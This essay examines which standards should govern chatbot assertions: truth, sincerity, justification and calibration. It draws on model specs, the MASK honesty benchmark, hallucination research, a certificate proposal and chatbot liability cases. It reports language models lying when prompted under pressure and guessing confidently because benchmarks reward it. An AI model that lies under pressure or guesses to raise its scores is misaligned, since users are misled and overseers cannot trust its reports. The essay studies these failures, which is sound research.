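*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to behave. It says Claude should be truthful, but explains this as sincerely asserting only what it believes to be true, which *Truthful AI* calls honesty. Calibration is a separate requirement, under which Claude should not convey more or less confidence than it has. Role-play and persuasive essays that a user has requested are exempt because they are not sincere assertions. Claude should also take responsibility for its mistakes and learn from them. By these standards, a false answer given on good evidence is a mistake but not dishonest. The document emphasizes honesty because people need to be able to trust what increasingly capable systems tell them, a reason the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. But that trust depends on accuracy as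 well as sincerity, because people have little reason to consult a sincere source that is often wrong.

OpenAI, by contrast, has separate rules for lying and factual error. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists rules from the February 2025 version of the company's document, including "Do not lie", "Express uncertainty" and a rule to avoid factual errors. The pharmacy answer obeys the rule against lying but breaks the rule against errors. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also ranks the possible outcomes of a factual question. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking depends on truth, so the pharmacy answer comes last however good its source was. But a model has to choose its answer before anyone knows whether it is right, so the ranking is not a rule about what to output.

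### Telling lies from mistakes

Many tests of "honesty" in language models measure how much the models know. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure honesty separately, using the traditional definition of lying. Each of their 1,500 test cases concerns a known fact, such as the U.S. poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4 per cent.

1. Give the model a prompt that puts it under pressure to say something false, for example by making it the spokesperson of an organisation that would benefit.
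2. In separate conversations, ask it about the same proposition three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no propositions, ask two indirect questions as well.
3. If the neutral answers agree with one another, treat them as the model's belief. If they do not, record that it has no belief.
4. Compare the statement made under pressure with the belief. If they conflict, count the statement as a lie.
5. Compare the belief with the known answer to measure accuracy.

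Suppose the poverty rate is 11.4 per cent, but a model consistently gives it as 9 per cent when not under pressure. If it also gives 9 per cent under pressure, it is honest but inaccurate, like the woman with the stolen cat. If it gives 11.4 per cent under pressure, MASK counts the answer as a lie, even though it is true. The would-be liar with a stray in his house would therefore be lying by both MASK's standard and the traditional definition.

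Ten leading models of early 2025 lied in between 26.6 per cent of cases (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63 per cent (Grok 2). None was openly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases, because models also often evaded the question. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60).

The word "lie" is open to challenge here, because Ren and colleagues built an intention to mislead into the scenarios and did not check for it in the models. The scenarios also vary widely. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds, including requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods and requests to generate disinformation. A ghostwriter who drafts a false press release does something wrong, but the client is the one who asserts it. Ren and colleagues did find that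 when they asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, in a follow-up meant to take it out of its role, its answers agreed with the benchmark in 83.6 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that the model's statements conflicted with what it would otherwise say, though a ghostwriter would make the same admission.

Newer results confirm that a model can become more honest while becoming less accurate. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 ordinary conversations and tested their honesty on 125 MASK cases, scored from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B's honesty score rose from 0.31 to 0.63, while its score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 0.82 to 0.73. The other two models became less honest, with Llama-3.1-8B falling from 0.50 to 0.34 on MASK and a version of DeepSeek-R1 from 0.68 to 0.42. When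 Shi and colleagues rewrote the same conversations so that their tone suited the subject, all three models ended up at about 0.7. None of this training specifically targeted honesty, so a developer who changes a chatbot's manner should check whether its honesty has changed too.

### Which norm do the models expect?

The models that Zheng and colleagues tested on Moore's paradox mostly rated a human speaker, Robin, as likely to say what she believed, even against her evidence. Each model rated how likely Robin was to use various sentences in 12 situations, and the researchers compared these ratings with the predictions of several norms. The most revealing situations are like that of a visitor to a glass skywalk who has seen the inspection results but is too frightened to believe that it is safe. Under a justification norm she may say that it is safe, while under a belief norm she may say that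 it is not.

The Qwen, Gemma and Claude models fitted the belief norm best. The K2 models fitted the two norms equally well when they reasoned before answering. The models often departed from their own ratings when interpreting one of Moore's sentences. With reasoning switched on, they accepted 27 to 58 per cent, depending on the family, of the situations in which, by those ratings, Robin would never have said the sentence.

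All of this concerns Robin, and a model that expects her to be sincere may itself still give in to a pressure prompt. The skywalk example also shows why sincerity alone would be a poor standard for a chatbot. People who ask whether the skywalk is safe want the inspection results, whatever the speaker believes. Lackey's teacher Stella taught her pupils what the evidence supported even though she believed otherwise, and a medical chatbot with a stubborn false "belief" about vaccines should do the same.

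### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for the birthday of one of the authors and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. People call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Part of their explanation concerns a model's initial training on human writing. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only if they appear in its training data. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), had argued that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues extend the argument. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a model at this stage to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This is because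 the number of facts that appear only once indicates how many others the data lacks.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but most tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right scores better on average than no answer.

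Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first leaves the other 40 blank and scores 60, while the second guesses, gets four of them right and scores 64. A developer who wants to top the rankings will prefer the second model, even though it gave 36 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. For example, a right answer might score 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −3. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

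p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−3) = 4p − 3.

This is positive only if p is above 0.75. At 80 per cent confidence, answering gains 0.2 points on average, and at 70 per cent it loses 0.2. The guesser in the example would now score 64 − 108 = −44, while the other model would still score 60. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above t. For a threshold of 90 per cent, the penalty is 9. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 per cent, but its own formula gives 3.

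This scoring rule combines two of the standards. It marks answers by their truth, so a model loses three points for a false answer however good its evidence was. But to score well, the model has to decide whether to answer by its confidence, because it can't check the truth directly. Williamson argued similarly that, for people, a rule requiring truth also creates a demand for evidence. With 80 per cent confidence, the model was right to answer even though it lost points, just as McKinnon's gambler was right to take a good bet even though she lost it.

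The threshold can also vary with the stakes, as it did for the host who was unsure whether there was cheese in his curry. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty for a wrong answer might reflect the harm the answer would do, but they think this is impractical because the harm depends on the question and on who is asking. They would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds, as long as the instructions state them.

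### A thousand claims at 98 per cent

Suppose a well-calibrated chatbot makes 1,000 claims, each with 98 per cent confidence. About 980 will be true and 20 false. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is less than two in a billion.

| Standard | Breaches among the 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| Truth | about 20 |
| Adequate support, if 98 per cent is enough | none |
| Adequate support, if 99 per cent is necessary | 1,000 |
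| Sincerity, if the system represents each claim as true | none |
| Calibration | none |

The 20 false claims break a truth norm, although the chatbot had no way of telling them from the rest. The support for all the claims was the same, so either all of them meet a justification norm or none do. They all meet it if the threshold is 98 per cent, and they all break it, including the 980 true ones, if the threshold is 99 per cent.

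The chatbot could avoid the 20 breaches of the truth norm only by withholding or hedging claims that are nearly always right. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system can avoid hallucinating entirely by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise saying "I don't know". But such a system is of little use for other questions. Hedging is less drastic, since "This is very likely true" is not false when the claim is wrong. Evans and colleagues worry, though, that people would ignore constant caveats, as almost everyone ignores terms of service.

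The 20 falsehoods can still do harm. At the same rate, a million claims would contain about 20,000 falsehoods, and far more people rely on a widely used chatbot than on any one careful human speaker. Errors may also cluster. If the pharmacist forgets to change his opening hours before a holiday, everyone who asks about them will get the same wrong answer. These are reasons to set a high threshold of support for such a chatbot, especially on dangerous subjects, but not to call a particular claim negligent because it turned out to be false.

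Calibration cannot be the whole standard either. A forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is well calibrated in a place where it rains on 30 per cent of days, but nobody can use her forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella. A system may also be well calibrated internally without expressing its uncertainty. *The Polite Liar* describes a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70 per cent confidence and gets exactly 35 right. Its internal probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but if it states all 50 answers flatly, it gives users 15 false answers without warning. Users need the confidence conveyed by a system's words to match the share of its claims that are true, and internal calibration is only a means to that. Further training can also make internal calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on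 multiple-choice questions after its initial training, but less so after reinforcement learning.

### No verdict without a certificate

Many philosophers have thought it improper to assert flatly that someone's lottery ticket has lost, even when the odds against it winning were a million to one. In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Jülich (2026) makes a similar complaint about chatbots that give verdicts on law, health or politics. We can learn from a process's reliability how often its verdicts are right, but not the grounds for any particular verdict. Jülich proposes that a system may flatly assert or deny such a claim only if it can produce a certificate, a record of its grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined".

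In his example, citizens ask a fictional chatbot whether a cabinet secretary has been seriously corrupt in awarding oil leases. A declared standard divides the question into four: whether the secretary held office, whether he awarded the leases on favourable terms, whether he received a benefit worth at least $500,000, and whether he received it in exchange for those terms. At first, the records put the value of the alleged benefit between $300,000 and $800,000. This range includes the threshold, and nothing yet links the benefit to the leases, so the chatbot answers "Undetermined". Later, a congressional committee reports that the secretary accepted payments in return for favourable terms, and new records put their value between $760,000 and $840,000. The chatbot may now assert that the secretary was seriously corrupt by the declared standard.

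A citizen can accept all these findings and still ask who chose the $500,000 threshold and why. Jülich considers this an advantage, because the certificate shows people exactly what to challenge. The institutions that set the threshold, not the machine, remain responsible for defending it.

The chatbot also needs a certificate to deny the charge, so before the committee reported, the lack of proof did not entitle it to say that the secretary was innocent. Jülich proves that a system that gave a certified yes or no to every question in its declared scope would be a method for deciding all of them within its limits of time and evidence. Where no such method exists, the system must leave some questions open, answer some without proper grounds, or narrow its scope without notice.

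Jülich's proposal requires strong justification, but not truth. If the committee had honestly reached the wrong conclusion, the chatbot's assertion would be false but still permissible. The proposal is also stricter than the norm that permitted the 1,000 claims, since a confidence of 98 per cent does not by itself identify the grounds for any of them. Jülich sets aside general norms for human speakers. He would ask more of machines because a machine's verdict may reach the public with no one clearly in a position to answer for it afterwards, as an identifiable journalist or expert can.

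That argument is weaker when a company openly stands behind its chatbot. It also requires someone to check the certificates. Jülich cites a 2026 experiment on political searches in which cues such as cited sources did not make people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer. Certificates could still help if journalists and auditors checked them for everyone else. For the pharmacy's closing time, a link to its website is enough, and Jülich does not ask for more in everyday matters.

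### What people and courts expect

Ordinary people seem willing to hold machines to a norm of sincerity. In his 2021 experiment *Can a Robot Lie?*, Markus Kneer found that people were about as ready to say that a robot had lied as that a human had. They also blamed the robot, and attributed an intention to deceive to it, to a similar extent. These judgments don't show whether people would make the same allowances for a robot's careful mistake as most of Kneer's participants made for June and her stopped clock. They might expect more of a machine, as they do of a calculator. Evans and colleagues argue that they should, because AI systems could plausibly meet higher standards than people do, and because checking their statements would be easier and less intrusive.

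Courts have mostly asked whether the company behind a chatbot took reasonable care. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. Another page of the airline's website said he could not claim it after travelling, and the airline refused to pay. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had the correct information on its own website, so the chatbot's false claim was unwarranted, which puts the airline in Colin's position rather than Ruth's.

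*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) had the opposite outcome. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described the suit as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist soon found that this was wrong and did not publish it. A court in Georgia dismissed Walters's defamation claim. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors, would not have taken the output as fact, and that Walters had suffered no loss. It also found no evidence of negligence. Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault for releasing a product that it knew could make mistakes, but the court replied that this standard would make the company liable however careful it had been, and so in effect declined to apply a truth norm to the company.

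Careful developers may still have to stop a falsehood from spreading. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg issued an interim order against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had claimed that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. Under German law, a person can obtain such an order without showing that anyone was careless. The developer may have had good reasons to trust its system when the claim first appeared, but they no longer justify letting the system repeat it.
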